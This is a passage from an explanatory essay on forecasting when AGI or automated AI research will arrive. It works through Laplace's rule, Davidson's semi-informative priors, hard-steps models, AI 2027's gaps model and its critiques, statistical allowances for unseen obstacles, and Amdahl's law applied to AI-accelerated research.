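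Redwood's experiments partly support Erdil's doubt. AI could finish software jobs about 20 times longer when the results were easy to check than it could on METR's standard tasks. Redwood had expected a factor of four. On two big, checkable programming projects, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a research task, improving something that experts had already optimised, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. That result was also easy to check, but the task needed good ideas. The AI was poor at finding them and at deciding which to pursue, and spent most of its time on small adjustments. Redwood thinks this kind of judgement is improving considerably more slowly than AI's general ability to carry out tasks.

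Much of AI research is like this, because an experiment can cost millions of dollars and nobody can run one that expensive a thousand times and keep the best result. Even in mathematics, only the finished proof can be checked. Alpöge has said that he guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude overtook him near the end, so a person supplied some of the judgement.

On the other hand, abilities do seem to spread beyond what AI can check for itself. No one can verify a political forecast when it is made. In 2025 de Neufville judged that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but by August 2026 AI forecasters held five of the top ten places in a leading tournament. Developers can train for this using old questions whose answers are now known, so forecasting is harder to check than programming but easier than, say, choosing a research programme.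 Redwood's impression is that ability drops sharply between tasks an AI can check for itself and tasks that only its developers can check, and that the further drop to tasks nobody can easily check seems much smaller. If so, AI's ability at the tasks that are hardest to check may not be far behind its ability at those its developers can check.

The most direct evidence would be a test of research judgement. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which one 2026 model matched human experts. But the group could only use tasks whose outcome it could verify, so the result doesn't show how well AI would choose between research directions that take years to prove right or wrong.

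## Estimating a yearly chance of success when the steps are unknown

Forecasters have been poor at judging which obstacles will last. One alternative method needs no list of obstacles and uses only how long people have been trying without success. It estimates a yearly chance of success, meaning the probability that a milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. The milestone is usually AGI, and the count of years usually starts in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field of research.

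### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the daily chance is fixed but unknown, and that before any observations, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

To apply this to AGI, we can picture the unknown yearly chance as a mark placed at random on a line from 0 to 1. Each year a dart lands at random on the line, and success means it lands to the left of the mark. All 70 darts so far have landed to the right. The mark and the darts make 71 points, which divide the line into 72 gaps. Because every point fell at random and we don't know how wide the gaps are, the next dart is equally likely to land in any of them. Only the leftmost gap means success, so the chance for next year is 1/72, or about 1.4%.

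After n failures, the chance is 1 ÷ (n + 2). Each further failure lowers it slightly, and the chance of ten more failures in a row is:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81 ≈ 88%

That leaves a 12% chance of AGI within ten years.

### Where the rule goes wrong

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried the rule and found two faults. Before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of success on the next trial. If each year counts as a trial, the researchers at Dartmouth should therefore have expected a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The early estimates also depend on the length of a trial. The ten-year chance rises to 99% with monthly trials and falls to 83% with two-year trials.

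A commenter defended the rule in the forum discussion of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*. The commenter argued that the people at Dartmouth really were very optimistic, and that the unit of time hardly matters once enough time has passed. The commenter is right about units, since 840 monthly failures give a ten-year chance of 12.5% and 70 yearly failures give 12.3%. But Davidson replied that the difference fades only after so long that, by the rule's own figures, AGI should almost certainly exist already. He also thought the optimism at Dartmouth was unreasonable, because even his best examples of fast, dramatic technical progress took more than 50 years on average, and those examples left out all the projects that failed.

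His strongest reply was about someone who isn't sure that AGI is possible. Suppose that in 1956 this person gave a 20% chance to AGI being impossible and otherwise trusted Laplace's rule. Under the rule, a run of 70 failures had only a 1 in 71 chance of happening, so the person should now be 95% sure that AGI is impossible, which lowers the ten-year chance to 0.7%. They end up too pessimistic because the rule starts too optimistically, with a 50% chance of success in the first year. If they had started with 1% instead, they would now be only 30% sure that AGI is impossible, and the ten-year chance would be 3.9%.

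### Davidson's four inputs

Laplace's formula gives the same answer as pretending to have seen one success and one failure before the real trials began, and then working out what share of all the trials succeeded. Davidson keeps this device and changes the numbers. His central version begins with one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures, so the chance in the first year is 1/300. After 70 real failures it is 1/370. The chance of success within ten years is:

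1 − 369/379 ≈ 2.6%

The forecaster has to choose four inputs:

- The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success on the first trial, before anyone has failed.
- The number of *virtual successes* (the imaginary ones) controls how quickly failures lower that chance.
- The *start date* determines how many failures count.
- The *definition of a trial* can be a year, or a certain amount of research or computing.

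If the first-trial probability is 1/N, there have been n failures and the number of virtual successes is v, the chance on the next trial is:

1 ÷ (N + n/v)

Davidson chose v by asking how far a run of failures should reasonably lower the estimated chance of success. An estimate that starts at 1/100 would fall after 50 failures to 1/600 if v is 0.1, to 1/150 if it is 1, and to 1/105 if it is 10. The first drop seemed much too large to him and the last too small, so he preferred values between 0.5 and 1. In the central version, using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the ten-year chance only from 2.6% to 2.2%.

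The first-trial probability matters much more. The table applies his formula to the ten years from the end of 2026, with one virtual success. The later start date is roughly when, on one estimate, a very large project could first afford a computer as powerful as a human brain.

| First-trial probability | Counting failures from 1956 | Counting failures from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 27% |
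| 1/50 | 7.8% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The count of trials could be started much earlier, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work. But technology advanced very slowly for most of history, so early years should count for less than modern ones. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technical progress, the seven thousand years from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years. If each had counted as a full trial, the estimated yearly chance of success would be close to zero.

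### Where the 1/300 comes from

In a prepublication review of Davidson's report, *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, the economist Robin Hanson (2020) contrasts ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them and make readers search. The assumption most worth looking for in Davidson's report is the first-trial probability, which Davidson based on four reference classes.

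| Reference class | What he took from it | First-trial probability | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field set out to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic reading | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | About ten, with fewer than 0.5 expected to succeed in ten years | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
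| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians solved about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year | 1/170 | Least |

He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, and called all four arguments fairly weak. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, gives his best guess as 4%. That is actually the chance of AGI by 2036 that he calculated from 1/300.)

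The 11 technologies all succeeded, so their median of 75 years leaves out fields that never reached their goal. Davidson tried to correct for this with a first-trial probability of 1/300, which gives a 25% chance of success within a century, much lower than the list alone would imply. But the size of the correction is a guess. The old rate for the mathematical class probably no longer applies, because AI has begun to solve famous conjectures.

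The forum commenter also suspected double counting. If people call AGI "highly ambitious" only because nobody has built it, the 70 failures count once in the choice of reference class and again in the formula. Davidson answered that the description would have been fair in 1956, since AGI would automate nearly all labour. He conceded that knowing about the later failures might still have influenced his range, which would make his figures too low.

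### Counting research instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI presumably has a better chance of producing AGI than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also counted each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial. He used percentages because he did not know even roughly how much work AGI would need. It could take ten or a thousand times as much work as people had already done.

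He assumed that AI research was growing by 11% a year, compared with a long-run average of 4.3% for American research as a whole. At those rates, one year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 years up to 2020 count as about 159 failures, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40 further trials. With one virtual success, the chance of succeeding within the next m trials is m ÷ (N + n + m − 1), so the chance of AGI by 2036 is:

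40 ÷ (300 + 159 + 39) ≈ 8%

Counting calendar years gives 4% for the same period. For the ten years from the end of 2026, counting research in this way gives about 5% instead of 2.6%.

Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system as a trial, which raised his central estimate for 2036 to about 15%. This version requires a forecast of spending, and he considered figures from $100 million to $100 billion for the largest training run by 2036, up from about $4.6 million in 2020. Anyone who repeats the calculation now should replace the early part of that forecast with what companies actually spent. Faster growth than he assumed means more future trials, but growth that has already happened without producing AGI counts as extra failed trials.

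| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 13% | 22% |

These are his chances of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020, after allowing for other start dates and numbers of virtual successes. He combined the three approaches, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8% (range 1% to 18%). For 2100 he gave 20% (range 5% to 35%). Updating on the fact that AGI had not arrived by 2025 lowers the 8% to 4.6%.

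### When several hard steps must happen in order

All these versions assume AGI could arrive in any year, including the first. But it may require several breakthroughs, each of which makes it possible to work on the next. A hard-steps model accounts for this sequence, and its user can guess the number of steps without knowing what they are.

Suppose researchers must complete three steps in order, at most one per year, and each year they have a 1 in 30 chance of completing the next one. Success is impossible in the first two years, and the chance in the third is 1 in 27,000. The yearly chance is about 0.1% in the tenth year, 0.6% in the thirtieth, and 1.5% in the seventy-first. It rises because researchers have probably completed some of the steps by the later years.

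After 70 years without AGI, the chance of success in the next ten years depends on how many steps remain.

| Steps remaining | Probability, given 70 years without AGI | Chance of finishing within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One | 46% | 29% |
| Two | 38% | 4% |
| Three | 16% | 0.4% |
| Unknown | – | 15% |

Knowing that only one step remained would nearly double the estimate, and knowing that two remained would cut it by almost three quarters.

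In Davidson's versions, the difficulty of each step is also unknown. The yearly chance then starts very low, climbs for several decades and then declines, because continued failure suggests that the remaining steps are harder than they seemed. He compared a ten-step model with the single-step one, choosing the inputs so that both gave the same chance of success within the first century. The ten-step model gave a lower yearly chance for about 50 years and a higher one after that, though within a factor of about two of the single-step model's.

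Adding steps can raise the chance of success today, which seems backwards. If the early decades had almost no chance of success, the same total probability for the century has to fit into the later ones. In a simpler model, where the steps can happen in any order, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036 for one step, 5.4% for two and 6.9% for a hundred.

The result depends on keeping that total fixed. A forecaster who thinks a hundred steps would take several centuries should lower the total, and could then get a very small chance for 2036. Davidson thought it unreasonable to be confident of this, given how often research fields have reached ambitious goals within a century, but he gave it some weight.

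He also assumed that the steps are independent, so completing 997 of 1,000 quickly would be no reason to expect the last three to be easy. In practice, it would be strong evidence that they are easy, as in the earlier example of easy and hard worlds.

### Was there ever a first trial?

Critics of Davidson's method argue that AGI is like the electric light bulb. Thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing one, because they had no useful source of electricity. By the time Thomas Edison was testing filament materials, most of what he needed existed, and each test had a real chance of working. If AI research had no chance of success in its early years, 1957 should not count as a trial, and the failure to build AGI that year is not evidence about the chance of success in 2027.

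Davidson accepts that a constant chance is unrealistic and suggests choosing a later start date or using a hard-steps model. He also argues that the trials are only a convenient way to describe a spread of possible waiting times. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means a 50% chance of success within 299 years. A forecaster can judge whether that 50% chance is reasonable without believing that anyone could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson expects other reasonable curves with similar inputs to change the answer by less than a factor of two, though he admits his argument for this isn't conclusive.

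The objection has little effect on the central estimate. Even if none of the 70 years counted as a failure, the ten-year chance would rise only from 2.6% to 3.2%. The objection matters much more to someone who starts with Laplace's 50%. The small change also shows that the history of AI contributes little to the 2.6%, which comes almost entirely from the choice of 1/300 as the starting chance, and so from judgements about which other technologies resemble AGI.

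### What the method leaves out

The more serious objection is that the method ignores how good AI has become. Davidson deliberately left this out by asking what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since learned only how much research and computing went into AI each year, and that nobody had built AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because AI was clearly still far from matching people. By late 2026 the omission makes them too low. The central version gives a median wait for AGI of another 369 years, which is not a sensible forecast given what current AI models can do.

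The method is also poor at distinguishing between milestones. Automated coding and full automation of the economy could be years apart, but the formula gives them different dates only if the forecaster chooses different inputs. Davidson acknowledges that small changes to a milestone's definition might not change his judgements.

His answer to both complaints is that the result is a starting point, which the forecaster then adjusts for other evidence. Bayes' rule shows how. A probability of 2.6% is the same as odds of 1 to 37. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI as capable as today's is 20 times as likely to exist in a world where AGI is less than ten years away as in a world where it isn't. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives:

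20 ÷ (20 + 37) ≈ 35%

The same evidence raises the 5% estimate from counting research to about 51%. The starting point therefore matters, but less than the judgement about the evidence. That judgement is difficult, and it is easy to count the same evidence twice. For example, AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad and its part in the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis both reflect better mathematical reasoning, so a forecaster who gives each its own factor of 20 will be far too confident.

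In late 2026 this calculation is most useful for checking other people's claims. Someone who starts from 2.6% and gives AGI only a 5% chance within ten years must think that today's AI is just twice as likely if AGI is close as if it isn't. That is hard to defend after the results of the past two years. Someone who gives 95% must think it is about 700 times as likely, which is also hard to justify with evidence that comes mostly from tasks a computer can check.

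The method is also a good answer to the argument that 70 years of failure make success soon very unlikely. Those years change little for someone who expected a long wait from the beginning. Estimating from 2020, Davidson found that the failures alone could not justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. Anyone who gave a lower figure had to believe that AGI was extremely difficult before the research began, or rely on evidence outside the method.

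The formula may be more useful for a single stubborn obstacle than for AGI as a whole, because there is often no visible progress to leave out. Suppose researchers have spent ten years looking for a missing idea, and similar problems suggest a first-trial probability of 1/20. With one virtual success, the chance of finding it next year is 1/30, and the chance within five years is:

5 ÷ (20 + 10 + 4) ≈ 15%

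A model that adds up named and unnamed delays can use a figure like this for one of its items.

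## Adding an allowance for unseen obstacles

After estimating how long the visible obstacles will take, a forecaster can allow for the rest in three main ways. The first is to multiply the total by a slip factor, and the second is to add an item called "other" to the list. The third is to treat the number of further obstacles as unknown, guess how many there are on average and how long each lasts, and calculate a spread of dates. The table applies each method to a milestone with two years of visible work left.

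| Method | Input | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Slip factor | 1.5, the average for ten 1950s weapons | 3 years |
| "Other" item | 13% of the total, a share taken from an AI forecast | 2.3 years |
| Unknown number of obstacles | 1.5 obstacles on average, adding two years each on average (invented) | Median just under 4 years |

Much of the difference comes from the inputs, since a smaller average number of obstacles would bring the last estimate close to the others.

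The slip factor has the best evidence because it comes from records of real projects. Its main weakness is that the allowance shrinks with the visible work. When two months of visible work remain, a slip factor of 1.5 allows one month for surprises, but a problem like the kitchen's blown fuse appears only at the end and could take much longer to fix. The records also include underestimates of visible obstacles, so a forecaster who has already corrected each of those estimates should use a smaller factor, but nobody has measured how much smaller.

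### The seven gaps in AI 2027

AI 2027's "benchmarks and gaps" model, published in April 2025, is a detailed example of the "other" item. It forecasts when an AI company will have a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic (then a part-time intern at METR) and professional forecasters at FutureSearch each supplied their own numbers.

The model starts from RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best human given eight hours per task. Such an AI still couldn't do an engineer's whole job, so they listed six gaps between the test and the job and added a seventh for "unknown unknowns". They defined a milestone for each gap that was strictly harder than the one before, so AI has to cross the gaps in order and the times are added together. The table gives the median time to cross each gap, in months at the 2024 pace of AI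 progress.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague description, without tests to check against | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
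| Everything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of the medians** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |
| **Share for "everything else"** | **13%** | **9%** | **20%** |

The simulation then shortens the total to account for AI speeding up research, so the 5.5 months in the table would take somewhat less calendar time.

Most of the gaps, including the last, follow lognormal distributions. Lifland's 80% interval for the last gap runs from 1 to 30 months, and the median of a lognormal is the geometric mean of those two limits:

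√(1 × 30) ≈ 5.5 months

The average is about 13 months, because a few simulations draw very long delays. The 5.5-month figure therefore understates Lifland's allowance, though most of the allowance comes from those long delays. The shares in the table are only rough, because when delays are skewed in this way and don't all rise and fall together, the median of their total is greater than the sum of their medians.

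The simulation also links the gaps, because if one ability is hard to achieve, the others probably are too. For each run, it draws a bell-curve number for each gap, with a correlation of 0.7 between them, and converts each number into a percentile for its gap. If one gap falls in the longest tenth of its distribution, any other gap has about a 47% chance of doing the same, compared with 10% without the link. As in the earlier example of easy and hard worlds, an unseen delay is more likely to be long in runs where the named ones are long, which makes very late dates more common.

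### How they chose the size of the last gap

AI 2027 gives no reasons for Lifland's 5.5 months or Jurkovic's 3. It gives four reasons for FutureSearch's 14.7, but they match word for word the four it gives for FutureSearch's estimate of the gap on working without tests, which looks like a copying mistake.

FutureSearch's Dan Schwarz gave the missing explanation in a separate post, where he named communication between AI agents as the main candidate for an unforeseen difficulty. Even on a well-defined job, such as making one piece of code run faster, a team of agents has to decide which approach to try first, who does which part and how to combine the results. The concern is sensible, but an obstacle that has been named is no longer unforeseen. It should have its own row, and the row for everything else then needs a new estimate.

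Comparing each allowance with the forecaster's named gaps shows roughly how many missing gaps it covers. Excluding the first gap, which is by far the largest for Lifland and Jurkovic, the medians for Lifland's named gaps average 3.8 months, so Lifland's allowance of 5.5 months covers about one and a half more gaps of that size. FutureSearch's allowance also covers about one and a half of its own, larger gaps, and Jurkovic's covers about one. The forecasters therefore disagreed much more about how long a typical gap lasts than about how many gaps were missing from the list.

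The fault-tree experiments suggest that the AI forecasters' shares of 9% to 20% may be too low. People in those experiments gave "other" at most 23% when it should have had at least 44%. However, the researchers knew which branches they had removed, whereas nobody knows what is missing from the list of gaps.

The forecasters also made adjustments outside the model. Lifland moved the median from 2028 to 2030, Jurkovic from 2027 to 2028, and FutureSearch from 2032 to 2033. Schwarz attributes FutureSearch's change mainly to specific risks, such as government intervention, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, or AI companies running into trouble or having other priorities. Lifland's change came mostly from instinct about unknown unknowns. It moved the date by more than a year, so most of Lifland's allowance for surprises was outside the row meant to contain it.

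These adjustments did not always widen the range. The final forecasts are wider than those from AI 2027's simpler model, which only extends the trend in task length. Jurkovic's 80% interval, for example, was 2025–2033 in that model and 2026–2040 in the final forecast. But the final interval was narrower than Jurkovic's interval in the gaps model, which extended to 2044.

### Objections to the gaps

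Critics said there was no particular reason to accept this list of gaps, because it left out the ability to come up with new ideas. Lifland replied that a superhuman coder hardly needs that ability. This is fair, since the definition covers carrying out experiments but not choosing them. But transformative AI would need original ideas at some point, so his reply doesn't help in estimating when it will arrive. The mathematical results of 2026, however, have made the gap in originality look smaller than it did when the critics raised it.

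They also argued that this way of forecasting has a poor record, because people find new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. Chess programs turned out to be useless at everything else, though some researchers had thought that playing chess well would require general intelligence. Lifland accepted the warning but thought it applied less here, because earlier tests had been more obviously far from real work. RE-Bench is closer to an AI researcher's job than chess is, but self-driving cars were already on real streets when their developers began to discover most of the rare situations, so a realistic test gives only limited protection against surprises. The model's seventh gap allows for surprises, but it is a single delay whose size doesn't depend on how many new problems appear as the earlier gaps are crossed.

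Critics also complained that the gap sizes were guesses about technology that didn't exist, so they couldn't be checked against data. The sizes were not always consistent with the simulation either. To estimate the gap for large codebases, Lifland assumed that the length of task AI could handle would be doubling every three months, but in runs where the doublings get faster, the simulation's own doubling time would by then have fallen to little more than one month. Critics also found that the simulation never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, and instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement.

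Lifland and Kokotajlo defended using judgement where data were missing. They called the model the least bad one available, paid one critic $500 for finding mistakes, and agreed that they could probably drop RE-Bench. Their defence is reasonable for the gaps, because leaving out a gap for lack of data amounts to guessing that its length is zero, which is usually a worse guess. But a long table of guesses can look like evidence, and readers could easily have thought that the dates came from measurements.

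Errors in the model mattered more than the seventh gap. In May 2025, Lifland revised the model after comments from a reader, and the median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. That 15-month shift was nearly three times the median allowance for unknown unknowns. The largest single change, about eight months, came from correcting how the model handled diminishing returns to research. A forecaster therefore needs to allow for mistakes in the forecast as well as unseen obstacles.

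### The December 2025 replacement

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that has no list of gaps. The new version starts from an estimate of how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can automate a company's coding, and then estimates when AI will reach that length. The required length has to account for anything that makes real work harder than test tasks.

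The two approaches can express the same allowance. In April 2025, Lifland thought that automating real coding work would take AI that could handle six-month tasks. Because METR's test tasks are easier than real work in several ways, and its human testers weren't the best in the field, Lifland raised the requirement to ten years on METR's scale. That is 20 times as long, or about 4.3 doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling:

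4.3 × 4.5 ≈ 19 months

Lifland's medians for the five gaps that this factor replaces, including the one for everything else, add up to about 18 months.

This works only if each doubling takes about the same time. The April model gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting from 4.5 months, even infinitely many doublings would then take only:

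4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

Suppose the forecaster allows for unseen obstacles by making the ten-year requirement a thousand times longer. This adds about 45 months to the forecast if the doubling time is constant, but only about five if each doubling takes less time than the last. If doubling times shrink in this way, almost no allowance of this kind can delay the forecast by much.

The replacement model is also very sensitive to this assumption. METR (2026) reports that changing only the parameter for how quickly doublings get easier or harder can move the date of automated coding between 2028 and 2050. It also points out that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves collaboration. We can therefore learn little from the trend about the gap that worried Schwarz most. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation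 in ~2032* (2026) replaces a model with 33 parameters with one that has 8, partly because complicated models can be more sensitive to their assumptions and harder to understand.

The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. The AI Futures Project attributes this mainly to changes in how it modelled AI's contribution to research. It found no new obstacle that explained the difference.

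Lifland again added an allowance outside the model, moving the median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. The slip factor, as a multiple of the time remaining, is about 1.3 for the median and 1.6 for the 90th percentile. The allowance covers unknown mistakes and limitations in the model, but also a visible obstacle, a possible shortage of training data. Lifland made a smaller adjustment for unknown mistakes than before because the new model was better tested.

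Kokotajlo adjusted the same model differently, keeping the median but widening the range in both directions. He gave a 9% chance of transformative AI within a year and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. He had noticed that AI kept overcoming the limitations people named, and he intuitively favoured earlier dates than the model's. So far his adjustment looks like the better choice, because the group moved its dates much earlier in November 2026.

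### An unknown number of further obstacles

Unlike the third method, a single "other" item with a lognormal distribution can't represent the possibility that the list was complete, because it always adds some delay. Suppose that two years of visible work remain and that the forecaster expects an average of 1.5 unseen obstacles. Each adds an average of two years, and AI developers have to deal with them one after another.

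The Poisson distribution is a common choice for the number of obstacles. It describes how many events occur when there are many independent opportunities and each is unlikely to produce one. With an average of 1.5, the chance of exactly n obstacles is:

e^(−1.5) × 1.5ⁿ ÷ n!

The chance of no delay (n = 0) is e^(−1.5) ≈ 22%, and the average delay is 1.5 × 2 = 3 years.

For the length of each delay, the example uses an exponential distribution, in which short delays are more common than long ones. The chance that one obstacle lasts longer than t years is e^(−t ÷ 2). For the milestone to arrive within four years, all the delays together must fit into two years. If there is one obstacle, the chance of this is:

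1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%

If there are two, they have to share the two years, and the chance falls to:

1 − 2 × e^(−1) ≈ 26%

Repeating this for larger numbers, and for a ten-year limit, gives the full result.

| Unseen obstacles | Probability | Arrival within 4 years | Arrival within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| One | 33% | 63% | 98% |
| Two | 25% | 26% | 91% |
| Three or more | 19% | 6% | 67% |
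| **Overall** | | **51%** | **91%** |

The median wait is just under four years, twice the time needed for the visible work, and the 80% interval runs from two years to a little under ten. The average wait is five years.

These figures depend heavily on the two guesses. If the average number of obstacles is 0.5 instead of 1.5, the average delay is one year, the same as with a slip factor of 1.5. The chance of no delay rises to 61%, and the chance of arrival within four years rises to 82%. Records of past projects can therefore help set the inputs, though they rarely show how many separate obstacles caused an overrun.

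The method also never gives an estimate shorter than two years, because it only adds delays. Ignoring the chance of faster progress is a serious omission after the early breakthroughs of 2026. The forecaster can correct it by replacing the fixed two years for visible work with a range that includes six months, in case an unexpected idea makes most of that work unnecessary.

### When the average is also a guess

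The example treats the average of 1.5 as if somebody had measured it. In practice, a forecaster who writes 1.5 may think that the true average could easily be 0.3 or 4. We can represent this by letting the average itself follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.5. The algebra then becomes simpler. The chance of no unseen obstacles is 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5) = 40%, and if there is any delay, its total length is exponential with an average of five years. The chance of a delay longer than t years is:

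0.6 × e^(−t ÷ 5)

The average delay is still 0.6 × 5 = 3 years, but the spread is different.

| Outcome | Average known to be 1.5 | Average uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 22% | 40% |
| Arrival within 4 years | 51% | 60% |
| Arrival within 10 years | 91% | 88% |
| Wait of more than 20 years | 0.4% | 1.6% |

Uncertainty about the number of remaining obstacles makes both a quick arrival and a very long wait more likely. In this example, the chance of waiting more than 20 years is more than four times as high, although the average delay is the same. The median moves earlier, so being less sure how many obstacles remain isn't by itself a reason to move it later.

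The tail becomes even fatter if the length of each delay is uncertain. Suppose Davidson's formula gives researchers a 1 in 30 chance of finding a missing idea next year. If that chance were fixed, the probability that they still lacked the idea after a century would be about 3%. But the formula lowers the chance after each year without success, so the probability that they still lack the idea after m years is 29 ÷ (29 + m), or 22% after a century. One obstacle of this kind can contribute more to the late end of a forecast than several ordinary ones.

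### Estimating what is left from what has turned up

The surprises met so far contain some information about how many remain. Suppose the forecaster in the last example has finished half the visible work and that unseen obstacles are equally likely to surface at any point. If the average were known to be 1.5, the forecaster should expect 0.75 more obstacles in the second half, whatever happened in the first. With an uncertain average, a trouble-free first half is evidence that the average is low, and a difficult one is evidence that it is high. If k obstacles turned up in the first half, Bayes' rule gives the expected number in the second half:

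3/7 × (k + 1)

That is about 0.4 if none turned up and 1.7 if three did. This gives the forecaster a rule, chosen in advance, for changing the allowance as work proceeds.

Software engineers have used a related idea since the 1970s to decide when a program is ready for release. In the simplest models, testers find the same fraction of the remaining faults each month, so the number of new discoveries falls steadily. If a team finds 40 faults in the first month, then 20, 10 and 5, each month's total is half the last, and the faults still to come are:

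2.5 + 1.25 + 0.625 + … = 5

If the team finds 20 bugs every month, the method can't estimate how many remain, and testing is probably far from complete. The rate of discovery is also informative only while the testers are searching, because it falls to zero when they stop, even if many bugs remain.

Good–Turing estimation answers a slightly different question, namely how likely the next problem is to be of a new kind. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has logged 200 problems of 40 different kinds, and 12 of those kinds have occurred only once:

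12 ÷ 200 = 6%

This works because we can treat an entry removed at random from the 200 as if it were the next problem. Its kind would be new to the log only if no other entry shared it, which is true of 12 of the 200 entries.

Many kinds of problem can remain even when the Good–Turing estimate is low. In the earlier example of rare situations on the road, failures became rarer as engineers worked through the groups, but each new group contained more kinds of problem than the last. A taxi service needs to know the chance of meeting a new problem on a given day, and Good–Turing estimates something close to that. The number of remaining problems also matters when a milestone requires people to overcome every obstacle.

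Good–Turing is also of little use for the largest obstacles to AI, because each tends to appear only once. If a history of the field lists eight major obstacles and each occurs once, the formula gives a probability of 8 ÷ 8 = 100% that the next one will be new. That would be right, but the formula doesn't estimate whether there will be another obstacle.

Comparing two people's lists may work better. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch have marks. As an invented example for AI, suppose one forecaster names 12 obstacles, another independently names 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second forecaster found two thirds of the first one's obstacles. If they also found two thirds of all the obstacles, the total is:

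10 ÷ (2/3) = 15

The two lists contain 14 different obstacles, so the estimate leaves one that neither forecaster named. This is probably too low, because AI forecasters read many of the same papers and so tend to think of the same obstacles and miss the same ones. The method also can't count obstacles that nobody could have imagined, since they have no chance of appearing on either list.

### Why obstacles are not random draws

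All these calculations roughly assume that every obstacle exists from the start and is equally easy to find. Real obstacles differ from this in several ways, some of which make the estimated date later and others earlier. The numbers below are again illustrative.

People find the obvious obstacles first, so those that remain are likely to be harder to notice and may be harder to overcome. Some can't appear until everything else works. The family with the new kitchen could have gone months without a surprise and still learned nothing about the main fuse. When obstacles can stay hidden this long, the forecaster shouldn't reduce the allowance after a first half without surprises.

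Overcoming one obstacle can also reveal others, as the critics of the gaps model said. If each obstacle reveals an average of 0.5 more, the expected total doubles from 1.5 to 3, and the average delay from three years to six. The chance of no delay stays at 22%, because further obstacles appear only if there is a first one.

Several obstacles may instead have a common cause. If unseen obstacles always come in groups of three, an average of 1.5 obstacles means an average of half a group. The chance of meeting none is then e^(−0.5) ≈ 61% instead of 22%. A single discovery might also remove a whole group. For example, a better way for AI to learn from experience might help with long projects, unfamiliar codebases and poor feedback.

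Finally, developers can choose a different route, as AI companies did when high-quality text looked likely to run out. If a milestone has three independent routes, each with a 22% chance of no unseen obstacles, the chance that at least one route has none is about 53%. That chance would be closer to 22% if the same obstacle could block every route, as when research teams all need the same missing idea.

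## Adjusting for AI that speeds up AI research

The estimates so far assume that work on each obstacle proceeds at an ordinary pace. That is reasonable for a railway, because the finished part can't help build the rest. But an AI model that is far from transformative can already write much of the code for training its successor and try out ideas that its developers had no time for. If AI helps remove the obstacles to better AI, delays get shorter, including those from obstacles that nobody has listed.

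### How much shorter?

Some of the time lost to any obstacle can't be hurried. Imagine that an AI company's models keep forgetting old skills as they learn new ones. Researchers might spend much of the next few months writing code and analysing results, which AI can speed up. They also have to wait for training runs, which take as long as the chips take. If f is the share of the delay that can't be hurried and the rest goes r times as fast, the delay shrinks to this fraction of its original length:

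f + (1 − f) ÷ r

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If f is 25%, AI can shorten three years of a four-year delay, and the remaining year is fixed. If r is 2, the three years become one and a half, and the whole delay takes 2.5 years, or 0.625 of the original. If r is 10, the delay takes 1.3 years, or 0.325 of the original, and no value of r can bring it below one year.

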